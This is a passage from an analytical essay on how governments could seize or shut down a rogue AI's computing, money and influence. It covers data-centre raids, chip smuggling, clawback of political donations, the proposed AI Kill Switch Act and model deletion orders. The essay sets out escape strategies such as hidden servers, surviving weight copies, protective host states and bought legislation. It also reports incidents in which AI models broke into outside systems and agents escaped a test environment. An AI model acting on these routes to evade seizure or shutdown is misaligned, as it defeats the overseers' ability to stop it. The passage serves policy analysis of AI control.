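The lessors therefore got a large part of their money back, and the airlines kept the aircraft, much as clawback would leave an AI with its servers. Western governments made the aircraft less useful by banning exports of spare parts, and Russian airlines took parts from some jets to keep others flying. But many of the aircraft were still carrying passengers years later. Such a slow decline would barely affect an AI that needed its equipment for only a few months.

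### Boarding tankers at sea

A state with a strong enough navy can sometimes seize a ship without another country's cooperation. On 10 December 2025 US forces descended from helicopters onto the Skipper, a tanker off the coast of Venezuela that was carrying nearly two million barrels of oil. An American court had issued a warrant for the ship about two weeks earlier. OFAC had sanctioned it in 2022, under a previous name, for its part in an oil-smuggling network that raised money for Hezbollah and Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The ship had been broadcasting a false position and flying the flag of Guyana without being registered there. No country was in a good position to object to the seizure, and the Americans took the ship to Texas.

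The crew of another tanker, the Bella 1, refused to let the US Coast Guard board in December 2025 and headed across the Atlantic. During the chase, the ship was renamed Marinera and joined the Russian register in an attempt to gain Russia's protection. US forces boarded it anyway in January 2026, between Iceland and Scotland. Russia protested but did not use force to stop them.

The Marinera and the stranded airliners all had Russian protection, at least nominally. The United States could seize the tanker because it was alone on the open sea, where American ships could reach it. Nobody proposed sending soldiers into Moscow's airports to recover a few hundred Boeings and Airbuses. Locating an asset helps only if an authority willing to seize it already has physical control of the place, or is able and willing to do what is needed to gain control.

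An AI choosing where to keep its property would therefore have to consider what the local government wanted. Fiji was glad to see a yacht leave because it was in the way at a wharf. Russia would have had to ground much of its airline fleet if it had given up the aircraft. Hiding the property might delay its seizure, but other countries would find it harder to seize property that the host government depended on.

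## Seizing data centres and computer chips

A large data centre is harder to hide or move than a yacht, but a single server fits in a cupboard and draws about as much power as a home car charger. The share of an AI's hardware that a government could seize therefore depends mostly on how much of it the AI keeps in one place. Even if police took all of it, copies of the AI's software could still be running on other machines.

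### What ties a data centre to a place

A data centre with thousands of AI chips needs far more electricity than an ordinary building. Its owner has to install transformers and request a grid connection from a utility, which can take years. Nearly all of the electricity turns into heat, so the site needs chillers or cooling towers, which are visible from the air. The site also needs fibre-optic cables, and local officials have to approve the building and often its backup generators. Epoch AI, a research group, has used satellite images and permits to estimate the size of the largest AI sites.

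The machines also need constant repair. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Hardware problems caused more than three-quarters of the interruptions. An AI running a site of that size would need technicians in the building and manufacturers willing to send parts. If they refused, many of the machines would still keep working for months.

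In December 2026 the data-centre company TeraWulf was planning to sell $5 billion of bonds to build a 401-megawatt site in Kentucky for Anthropic, according to the technology site Paktechstan. The chips would cost much more. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that a data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, including its computers, which would put a site of this size at $20 billion to $24 billion.

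Smaller installations are much harder to notice. The table compares the Kentucky site with some of them. The H100 and the newer Blackwell are Nvidia accelerators, chips designed for AI calculations.

| Installation | Power | Rough cost | American homes using as much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server with eight H100 chips | 10 kW | $300,000 | 8 |
| One rack with 72 Blackwell chips | 130 kW | $3 million | 110 |
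| Ten such racks | 1.3 MW | $30 million | 1,100 |
| The Kentucky site | 401 MW | $20–24 billion | 330,000 |

If the ally's company spent $30 million of the $40 million on computers, it could put roughly ten racks in its warehouse. The power company would know that the warehouse used a lot of electricity, but a cold store or a small factory can use just as much, so investigators would need another reason to suspect it. Electricity use would be almost no help in finding a single server.

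Police sometimes find small sites while looking for something else. In May 2021 officers in England's West Midlands raided an industrial unit they believed was a cannabis farm, partly because a drone had detected heat coming from it. They found about 100 computers mining bitcoin with stolen electricity.

The amount of hardware an AI holds also limits what it can do. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so running one copy would take two servers, which are easy to hide. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, so an AI that wanted to build a stronger successor quickly would probably need a site that investigators could find. The headquarters in Karnofsky's scenario would also become easier to notice as the AIs added servers.

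### Rented computing

If an AI rents its computing, nobody has to seize anything. The provider owns the machines and can simply end the service.

Amazon did this to Parler, a social network, in January 2021, a few days after the attack on the US Capitol. It stopped hosting Parler after about a day's notice, and a federal judge refused to order it to restore the service. Parler still had its software and data, though, and was back online with another host in mid-February. A provider can therefore act much faster than a court, but the customer may be able to start again elsewhere.

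Customers can also put their own servers in someone else's building. The landlord can cut off the power and network connection but doesn't own the machines, so the customer may be entitled to collect them.

A cloud provider will end a customer's service only if it knows there is a problem. Providers can see who pays and how much computing the customer uses, but they do not normally inspect what the customer's programs do. A government could cut off an AI's accounts within a day of identifying them, but finding them might take much longer.

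There seems to be no public record of an AI buying a server for itself. In the incidents that developers and a British government institute disclosed in summer 2026, models used other people's computers. Advisor Perspectives' *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* (2026) lists several. A Meta model broke into another company's service after someone gave it internet access by mistake. Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude model accessed outside systems. Two OpenAI agents worked together during a security test to break out of a closed environment and get online.

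AIs have bought other things, though. In a 2025 experiment, a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's office and ordered the stock. Ordering a server would be similar if a human ally supplied the bank account and delivery address. The lack of known cases is therefore better evidence of what AIs have tried to do, or had the chance to do, than of whether a seller would stop them.

### A German bunker and bitcoin machines

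On 26 September 2019, about 650 German police officers took part in an operation against CyberBunker, a company that rented out servers housed in a former military bunker in Traben-Trarbach. Its customers included people running illegal drug markets. Police arrested several of CyberBunker's operators at a nearby restaurant and seized around 400 servers from the bunker.

The investigation took about five years, even though the bunker's location had never been a secret. Renting out servers is legal, so the police needed evidence of what the operators knew about their customers. In December 2021 a court in Trier convicted eight people of taking part in a criminal organisation but acquitted them of helping with the customers' individual crimes.

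The raid took the servers offline at once, but months later infected computers around the world were still trying to contact the bunker's old internet addresses for instructions.

Lenders have taken far more computers than the German police did, and with much less trouble. Bitcoin-mining companies run large numbers of specialised machines that earn newly issued bitcoin. Many had borrowed to buy the machines and could not repay their loans after the price of bitcoin fell in 2022. In August that year Stronghold Digital Mining agreed to hand about 26,200 machines to the lender NYDIG, which cancelled $67.4 million of debt. Core Scientific gave NYDIG about 27,400 machines in early 2023 to settle $38.6 million. In both cases the lender had a contractual right to the machines and knew where they were, and the borrower was willing to give them up.

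A lender can still lose money on such a deal. Iris Energy owed about $104 million on machines that it thought were worth only $65 million to $70 million. Separate subsidiaries had borrowed the money against the machines, so the parent company let them default.

In July 2021, police in Miri, Malaysia, used a steamroller to crush 1,069 cryptocurrency-mining machines, worth about $1.25 million, which they had seized from people accused of stealing electricity. A government that only wanted to disarm an AI could likewise destroy its servers instead of selling them.

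### The smuggled Nvidia chips

US export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, and prosecutors have charged several groups with evading them. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) counts four cases since November 2025, with eleven defendants and about $974 million in chips, servers and payments. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds a fifth. It describes relabelled goods, shipments through Southeast Asia and companies that looked legitimate.

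In the largest case, prosecutors say the defendants sold $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which sent about $510 million worth on to China. In a new indictment in December 2026, prosecutors added a defendant and alleged that some of the diverted technology was for Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and its customers, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). In another case, agents arrested the owner of a California technology company on 1 October 2026 for allegedly using false paperwork to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

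Known seizures are small by comparison. A Houston company exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. By December 2025 the government had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash in that investigation. Even if all of this was hardware, the government had seized only about a third of the chips. Dennis reports that in the Tampa case, a company posing as an estate agent had already exported 400 older A100 chips when authorities stopped a shipment of 50 H200s.

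If the government took nothing else of much value, it recovered about 5% of the $974 million. Prosecutors don't always announce what they hold, so the share may be higher. But court cases leave out undetected smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. At $30,000 per chip, the $50 million seized in the Houston investigation would be equivalent to fewer than 1,700 chips.

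Jensen Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

These cases are only a partial guide to what would happen to an AI's hardware. American agents cannot collect chips that are already in China, because no authority there is willing to help, but they could seize the hardware in the ally's warehouse if it were in the United States. Still, the smuggling shows that buyers using front companies can acquire hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of controlled hardware before anyone stops them. That is much more than the $40 million in the example, and the ally's company would not need to break export law.

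### How fast a seized chip loses value

Yachts are expensive to keep, whereas chips cost little to store but go out of date. Epoch AI found that the performance buyers got for each dollar they spent on graphics chips doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. If that continues, the price of an old chip has to halve every two and a half years for it to compete with new ones. After *t* years, its value would be:

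value = original price × 2^(−*t*/2.5)

That is a fall of about 24% a year. Large cloud companies use a similar rate in their accounts, where they usually spread the cost of a server evenly over five or six years. The table applies both methods to a $30,000 chip.

| Time since purchase | Price halves every 2.5 years | Cost spread over six years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $22,700 | $25,000 |
| 2 years | $17,200 | $20,000 |
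| 3.5 years | $11,400 | $12,500 |
| 5 years | $7,500 | $5,000 |

The US government took almost three and a half years to auction the Amadea after getting a warrant for it. If it took as long to sell the AI's ten racks, which cost $30 million, it could expect to get about $11 million to $13 million for them.

Market prices can move much faster than this. The price of the most efficient bitcoin-mining machines fell 87% between May 2021 and December 2022, from about $119 per terahash (a unit of mining speed) to less than $16. That is a loss of about 10% a month. Those machines can do only one job, so their price depends heavily on the price of bitcoin. AI chips have more uses, and a shortage can support the value of old ones. In November 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave said that a customer had renewed its contract for more than 10,000 H100s at a price within 5% of the original.

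Selling the chips quickly would preserve more of their value. The federal rules that governed the Amadea also let a judge order an early sale if property is at risk of deterioration. The judge would have to decide whether a working chip that is becoming obsolete counts as deteriorating. The government might also be reluctant to sell, because the AI could buy the chips back through another front company.

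### Rules on where chips are

Congress is close to requiring a way to check where exported chips are. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department order such checks for advanced AI chips abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

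The bill's supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the banking committee, signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His approval was the last one the sponsors needed, according to Faisal (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026), so the measure was likely to pass but was not yet law. A companion bill, the AI Overwatch Act, is also meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres.

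The government would have up to a year after the law passed to require the checks, and could choose between methods including inspections, company statements and signals that show roughly where a chip is. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the bill's call for "periodic" inspections because owners who know when inspectors are coming can move the chips first. She thinks visits should be random or at very short notice. The criticism is sensible, but the Commerce Department could fix the problem in its own rules.

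In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements potentially infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it. Nvidia has since said it will make some overseas cloud companies verify where its chips are, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

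These rules would help only a little against an AI. The version of the bill that Rehman quotes covers chips that someone exports, or transfers within a foreign country, so it would not cover chips that an American company bought at home and kept there. The checks are also meant to show whether a chip has reached a forbidden country. A signal that places a chip somewhere in Malaysia would help an export inspector but would not lead police to a particular building. Many older chips would have no tracking. The rules would be more useful if Congress extended them to domestic sales and kept a register of owners, because investigators could then start from a list of large buyers.

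### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lawmakers have also proposed a power to turn off dangerous AI systems without seizing anything. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. They did so after OpenAI admitted that its models had hacked into a major repository of computer code, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Lieu's office. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

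The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress, would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. A company would have to keep the ability to shut down such a system if it offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could change these definitions by rule.

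The secretary could order a shutdown after any of the following:

- someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its makers did not intend and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage;
- the system hides its abilities, intentions or actions from the people or programs monitoring it;
- the system pursues a goal that nobody gave it, for example by getting hold of its own weights without permission.

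These count only outside structured testing. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail, and the company could also go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, enough to take a full year's revenue in 25 days from a company with the minimum revenue of $500 million.

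A shutdown order under the bill would be much faster than forfeiture and would not require a crime. It would work well on a model that is still running on its developer's computers. But the ally's company doesn't sell access to its AI, so the bill would not cover the company, however dangerous the AI was. If the AI had stolen its weights from a developer, the secretary could order the developer to shut down its own copies, but the copy in the warehouse would keep running. The bill also requires the company to preserve the weights after a shutdown. Investigators would need them, but someone would have to guard them.

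### Could sellers keep computing from an AI?

AI safety researchers disagree about how easily governments could stop a runaway AI from paying for computing. Some think the payments are a weak point because only a few companies make advanced chips or rent them out in large numbers. An AI that runs more copies of itself can do more work, but it also needs more hardware and leaves more evidence.

Others think policing small purchases would be nearly impossible. Private owners around the world already have many suitable chips, including powerful gaming cards. Some sellers and rental firms ask customers for very little information. If the United States and its allies made their rules much stricter, other countries might keep looser ones to attract business. On this view, an AI could survive as many small, separate operations, much as criminal hacking groups have survived years of police attention.

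The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Someone who doubts that police could find every small cluster can still accept that governments could keep an AI from acquiring even 5% of the world's AI chips. Most of the supply passes through a few companies, which could refuse to sell. The smuggling cases suggest that cutting off the supply would take time, since front companies obtained very large orders from legitimate suppliers before prosecutors acted. But those suppliers may not have checked their customers at all, and any checks they made were for links to China. They would presumably take more care if a government had warned them that an AI was buying chips.

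An AI with a few dozen servers could not train a leading model in a reasonable time, but it could run copies of itself that earn money, deceive people or break into other computers. It could then add stolen computing to what it had bought. Better software also lets the same hardware run more capable models, so a cluster that is harmless today might be dangerous in a few years. Limits on large purchases are worth having, but governments should expect smaller clusters to become a concern over time.

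### Copies that survive a seizure

An AI's weights are a file, so if someone copies them to another computer, police who seize one machine still leave the weights on the other. A terabyte of weights fits on a drive the size of a pack of cards, and an ordinary one-gigabit connection can transfer it in a little over two hours, which is faster than any forfeiture procedure.

Swedish police seized the servers of the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay on 31 May 2006. The site was back within three days, running on other machines, because its operators had kept what they needed to rebuild it.

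However, a copy can't do anything without a computer to run on. Suppose the AI runs on 720 chips in the warehouse, and another copy runs on two hidden servers with eight chips each. If police take the warehouse, the AI loses about 98% of its chips. The remaining copy can still work, and may know everything the others knew, but it can do far less at once. To recover, it has to steal new hardware or buy it from sellers who have heard about the raid.

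Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building a superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, expect an AI to prepare for a raid in advance. *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives two reasons why unplugging a dangerous AI is difficult. Companies are reluctant to switch off something that earns them money, and they have explained away earlier warning signs. A sufficiently capable AI would also hide its plans until it had escaped. By the time anyone noticed, it could have copies in a hostile state's data centre, or smaller copies on stolen computers.

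A law like the AI Kill Switch Act could partly solve the first problem, since the company would no longer have the final say. The second is harder. Developers discovered the incidents of summer 2026, which is some evidence that AIs at that level leave traces, but an AI that hid successfully would not be among the known incidents. The argument also depends on the AI finding enough hardware for its escaped copies, and a more capable model may need more. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to solve this by making smaller, more efficient copies, which seems possible for an AI that designs software better than people do.

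Once copies had spread around the world, governments would have only drastic ways of attacking all of them at once. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines three:

- **An electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear explosion high above the Earth can damage electronics over a wide area. It would also damage power grids, and the hospitals and water systems that depend on them.
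- **A global internet shutdown.** This would cut the copies off from each other and from their income. It would do the same to most of the world's businesses, and each copy could go on running on its own machine.
- **Specialised AI programs.** Governments could release other AI systems to fight the rogue one. They would have to trust these systems to attack the right target and stop afterwards.

Vermeer is considering an AI that poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to people or governments. No government would choose the first two options to deal with a few hidden servers, because those options would probably do more harm than the AI could. The period before the copies spread is therefore much more valuable to anyone trying to stop them.

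Governments might also lose part of that period working out what was happening. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players had to determine what the attack meant for national security before recommending a response. In a real attack, officials might at first suspect a foreign government or a criminal gang, and send investigators to the wrong computers.

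## What recovery does not undo

A court can return every stolen dollar to its owner without undoing what the thief did with the money. Suppose an AI's company gives $5 million to a group that supports a candidate for the US Senate, and the candidate narrowly wins. Three years later, a trustee recovers the full sum from the group. The creditors have lost nothing, but the senator is still in office and has been voting on laws for three years.

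Recovering all the money satisfies creditors but rarely reverses what the spending achieved. The objection about spent money is therefore hardest to answer on this point, since it holds even after full recovery.

### Stanford's political donations

Allen Stanford, whose bank ran the Ponzi scheme advertised on the Golf Channel, also gave money to both main American parties. The Fifth Circuit's *Janvey v. Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee, Inc* (2013) lists 49 contributions that he, his finance chief James Davis and his companies made between February 2000 and May 2008.

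| Recipient | Contributions |
|---|---|
| Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee | $950,500 |
| National Republican Congressional Committee | $238,500 |
| Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee | $200,000 |
| Republican National Committee | $128,500 |
| National Republican Senatorial Committee | $83,345 |
| Total | $1,600,845 |

Stanford's receiver, Ralph Janvey, sued the five committees in February 2010 for what he put at about $1.8 million. The committees argued that he had sued too late, and did not try to show that they had given equivalent value for the donations. Texas law allows four years from the payment or, if later, one year from when the claimant could have discovered it, and the committees had reported the donations publicly at the time.

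The Fifth Circuit held that the year starts only when the claimant could have discovered that the payment was fraudulent. Outsiders could not have known that until an accountant had examined Stanford's books, and Davis did not plead guilty until August 2009. Janvey could therefore recover even the donations from 2000. The committees also argued that, for political contributions, federal law overrode the Texas statute, but the court upheld the judgment against them in March 2013.

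The ruling came thirteen years after the first donation. A senator who won in 2000 with a committee's help had finished a six-year term before the court appointed Janvey, and one who won in 2006 had finished in January 2013, two months before the ruling.

### FTX's political donations

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, three days after that year's congressional elections. Estimates of its executives' political donations depend on what they include. The Los Angeles Times' *Sam Bankman-Fried prosecutors allege plot to shape crypto policy* (2023) put donations by top executives in the 2022 elections at $70.5 million. The bankruptcy estate was reviewing up to $93 million given between March 2020 and November 2022, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Starts to Claw Back $93M in Political Donations to 200 Lawmakers* (2023). Prosecutors said Bankman-Fried had used more than $100 million of stolen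 customer money for political donations, according to Cohen's *Bankman-Fried used $100 million in stolen FTX funds for political donations* (2023). An internal spreadsheet at his trading firm, Alameda Research, recorded a similar sum, according to Fortune (2023).

The FTX estate asked recipients in December 2022 to return the money voluntarily, then wrote to them individually in February 2023 with a deadline of the end of that month. FTX warned politicians in *Confidential Letters Follow Public Request on December 19, 2022* (2023) that giving an equal sum to charity would not end their liability. The Justice Department also told members of Congress by letter that the donations appeared to be proceeds of crime and open to forfeiture (Raw Story's *Feds expand their quest to claw back crypto-bro cash from big-time politicians*).

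Some politicians paid quickly, but most of the large groups took two years or more. The table shows how much several super PACs (groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) have repaid. It draws on NOTUS's *Political Committees Are Still Forfeiting Crypto Kingpins’ Tainted Contributions* (2026) and Shaw's *Dem Super PACs Refund FTX Money Under DOJ Pressure* (2025).

| Super PAC | Repaid | When |
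|---|---|---|
| House Majority PAC (Democratic) | $6 million | November 2024 |
| Senate Majority PAC (Democratic) | $2 million, with $1 million still owed | December 2024 and December 2025 |
| Future Forward (Democratic) | $3.35 million | February 2025 |
| Women Vote (Democratic) | At least $1.75 million, with $650,000 still owed | February 2025 to April 2026 |
| Congressional Leadership Fund (Republican) | $825,000 | July 2025 |
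| Senate Leadership Fund (Republican) | $1.05 million | August 2025 |

The two Republican groups settled on secret terms. But White reports in *Not just one bad apple* that the estate had sued them for $2.75 million and $3.5 million, so each paid exactly 30% of the claim. White lists them among 14 groups sued for a total of about $40 million. Another of the 14, One Nation, had received $15.5 million.

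In December 2024 the estate reported recovering $14.5 million in political donations (The Defiant's *FTX Debtors Retrieve $14.5M of Political Donations*). That figure included the full $3 million due from Senate Majority PAC, though the group had not yet paid all of it. Excluding what was still owed and adding the later payments in the table gives about $20 million, a fifth of the $100 million. The total is probably higher, since some groups have not said what they paid.

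Recovering Bankman-Fried's political donations did not change the results of the 2022 elections. When House Majority PAC returned its $6 million, the representatives elected that year were within weeks of finishing their two-year terms. A bankruptcy court can't remove a member of Congress, because the Constitution leaves each chamber to judge its own members' elections. The repayments left the recipients with less to spend on the 2026 campaign, but Bankman-Fried had already had whatever benefit the donations brought him.

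### What the donations bought

That benefit may have been small. White reports that a group run by Bankman-Fried's brother wrote in a spreadsheet that several dozen candidates it had backed "are in congress and owe us favors". Another group, founded by an FTX executive, pushed for bills that would have moved oversight of cryptocurrency tokens away from the Securities and Exchange Commission. Neither of the bills White names became law. The favours did not keep Bankman-Fried out of prison either. A judge sentenced him to 25 years, according to the Department of Justice's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years*.

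The law has no direct way to undo the gratitude a donation creates. Prosecutors can charge a politician who sells a vote, or a donor who hides where a contribution came from. Ryan Salame, who founded the group that pushed for the bills, went to prison partly for illegal contributions, but his conviction did not oblige any recipient to vote differently. Exposure probably did more than any court to discourage politicians from returning the favours, because they did not want to be associated with FTX.

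People disagree about how much money can buy in politics. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs spent $250 million on the 2026 elections and that, in races where the money could have made a difference, most of it supported losing candidates. Campaign Legal Center argues in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) that super PAC spending can decide who runs, who wins and how the winners vote. The Center campaigns against big money in politics, so we would expect it to take this view, but counting winners would miss a legislator who changes position for fear of facing a well-funded opponent. White's results are good evidence that donors can't simply buy seats, but weaker evidence about what legislators do afterwards.

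### Work, research and publications

Clawback is least effective against payments for services that achieved something, because a supplier who did useful work at a fair price can normally keep the fee. FTX's estate is suing the marketing consultant Neil Patel over $30.8 million. It says $14.8 million of that was for a four-month search for another consultant that found no one. If that is true, the estate has a good claim, but the search also produced nothing for a court to undo.

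The estate's suit against Silver Miller, a Florida law firm, is more relevant to an AI. According to the estate, FTX agreed to pay the firm $70,000 a month for very little legal work because it wanted the firm to promise not to act against FTX's interests for five years. A court could order the firm to repay the money, but it could not undo the months in which a likely opponent had taken no action against FTX.

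An employer also keeps what its engineers built and taught their colleagues. Courts sometimes stop a company from using knowledge it should not have. In 2017 a federal judge ordered Uber to return files that an engineer had taken from Waymo, Google's self-driving car business, and to keep him away from work on laser sensors. But that order depended on Waymo's claim to the information, and nobody would have a similar claim if the engineers had sold the AI's company only their own skill.

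Research can also outlast its funding. FTX gave $750,000 to a company that planned a documentary on the origins of Covid-19. White points out that the company released a 90-minute film in 2024, although the estate said no such film existed. Viewers would still remember the film if the grant were repaid. If research leads to a patent, a trustee may be able to sell the patent for creditors, but the published findings remain available to everyone.

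American courts very rarely forbid publication, and an order works only while the information is still secret. In March 1979 a judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper had published a letter containing much of the same information. An AI that wanted to spread dangerous instructions could post them in many places before anyone knew to stop it.

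### Ordering a company to delete its model

Courts and regulators can do more about trained models. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has required several companies to destroy models they built from improperly obtained data.

In 2019 the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, to delete data it had taken from Facebook users and "any algorithms or equations" derived from it. The firm had used the data to build profiles of voters and target advertising before the 2016 presidential election, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Cambridge Analytica was already bankrupt by the time of the order. The order could stop a successor from using the profiles, but the election had taken place three years earlier.

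In 2021, the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage business that was still operating. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had switched on face recognition for most users without asking and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The settlement required the company to delete those photos and the models it had developed from users' pictures. The World Privacy Forum reports that Commissioner Rohit Chopra called this a correction, because earlier settlements had let companies keep technology that got much of its value from improperly obtained data.

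Similar orders followed against Weight Watchers, Ring, Edmodo, Rite Aid and Avast, according to a review by Margot Kaminski on the legal website Jotwell. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the FTC could not use one of its main powers to recover companies' past profits. The legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend thinks the FTC can still order deletion, since this controls what a company does in future and takes no money from it. Federal copyright law also lets courts order the destruction of equipment used to make unlawful copies.

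In *Ordering Model Deletion*, Wilf-Townsend (2024) argues that ordering a company to delete a model would often be disproportionate and unlawful. If a company trained a large language model on a huge collection of text and only a little of it was unlawful, most of the model's value came from elsewhere. He wants courts to consider how much the unlawful data contributed, how badly the company behaved and whether a milder remedy would work.

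Another scholar, Christina Lee, distinguishes deletion as a punishment for misusing data from deletion as a kind of product recall. A recall depends on whether the product is dangerous, not on whether its maker did anything wrong. The EU's AI Act already lets authorities recall AI systems. A recall would be a better basis for action against an AI's company that had bought all its training data honestly. Lee warns that deletion can hurt innocent businesses that have built products on the model, but she accepts that a very large danger might justify it.

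A deletion order also depends on the company's willingness to obey it. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company. Clarifai confirmed in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos and any models trained on them (The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026)). Nobody outside the company knows whether models derived from the deleted ones still exist elsewhere.

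The FTC's settlement with OkCupid did not require any deletion. On the day it was announced, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people regard deletion orders as "more extreme measures", though he did not rule them out (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). An honest company will usually comply with such an order, but an AI that had copied its model to a hidden server would ignore it.

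### How much an owner keeps after a seizure

A simple formula separates what an owner gets from using a thing from what survives its loss:

benefit kept = (benefit per month of use × months before seizure) + whatever outlasts the seizure

Seizing a yacht stops its owner from using it but does not undo the benefit the owner has already had. If the owner values using it at $2 million a month and the police seize it after a year, that benefit is $24 million.

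The computing cluster in this example is the ten racks in the warehouse, which hold 720 chips. If computing is worth $3 per chip per hour, the cluster provides about $1.6 million of computing in a 730-hour month. Suppose the AI uses half of it, worth $0.8 million a month, to earn money and the other half to train a new model. Training takes a year. The finished model is worth $20 million to the AI if it can keep a copy, and an unfinished one is worth nothing.

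| Seizure after | Yacht | Cluster, no copy survives | Cluster, a copy survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $2 million | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
| 6 months | $12 million | $4.8 million | $4.8 million |
| 12 months | $24 million | $9.6 million | $29.6 million |

Seizing the yacht after six months instead of twelve halves the owner's benefit, while seizing the cluster six months earlier cuts the AI's benefit by 84%, because the model is not yet finished. The 84% figure depends on the assumption that an unfinished model has no value. If a half-trained copy were worth $5 million, the AI would keep $9.8 million after six months, about a third of what it would have had after twelve.

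Only the months in which the owner can still use the asset count. The 17 years of litigation over Madoff's payments would not count, nor would the long wait for a buyer for the yacht Amadea. A freezing order ends the owner's use of a yacht in port, but the months continue to count for servers that are still running.

The formula leaves out what creditors recover, because the AI has had its $29.6 million of benefit whatever they get.

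### What the AI needs afterwards

The $20 million assumes that the AI can make full use of the model after the raid. If it has only two hidden servers left, with 16 chips in total, their computing is worth about $35,000 a month at the same price. If the servers last two years before they break down or the police find them, their computing is worth about $840,000 in total, and the total benefit falls from $29.6 million to $10.4 million. This is a rough guide, because a very capable model might earn many times what its chips would cost to rent.

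Most other purchases also require the AI to keep paying. A data centre needs electricity and spare parts, engineers stop working when their wages stop, and politicians need money for their next election. Political donors seem to know that a single round of donations doesn't buy lasting loyalty. The cryptocurrency industry spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections, by White's account, and its super PACs were spending heavily again two years later.

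An early purchase therefore gives an AI lasting power mainly if it ends the AI's dependence on suppliers or prevents the seizure.

Ending the dependence would be very expensive. An AI could buy its own power station, but it would also need chips, and only a few companies can make advanced ones. It would have to build or control a large part of an industrial economy before anyone objected. It would be cheaper to get other people to pay. If the AI published its weights and they were useful, thousands of people might run copies on their own machines, without knowing or caring who had made the model. Those copies would not necessarily work together, but no single supplier could cut them all off.

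Preventing the seizure might be easier. The AI could put its servers in a country whose government needed them, as Russia needed its leased airliners, or it could arm the site, as in Karnofsky's scenario. It could also pay for political influence. If legislators whose campaigns it had financed passed a law against seizing data centres without a criminal conviction, the law would stay in force until another majority repealed it, even if every donation had gone back to creditors. Such a law is probably the most dangerous thing an AI could buy with political money, since it would let the AI keep using everything else it owned for months or years longer. It would also be hard to get. FTX's executives gave around $100 million, and neither of those two bills became law.

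Some harm continues without further money or political support. If an AI spends $1 million on a laboratory and releases a virus from it, police can close the laboratory and a court can sell the equipment, but neither will stop the virus from spreading or cure the people infected. To prevent this harm, suppliers would have to refuse the order before the laboratory opened.
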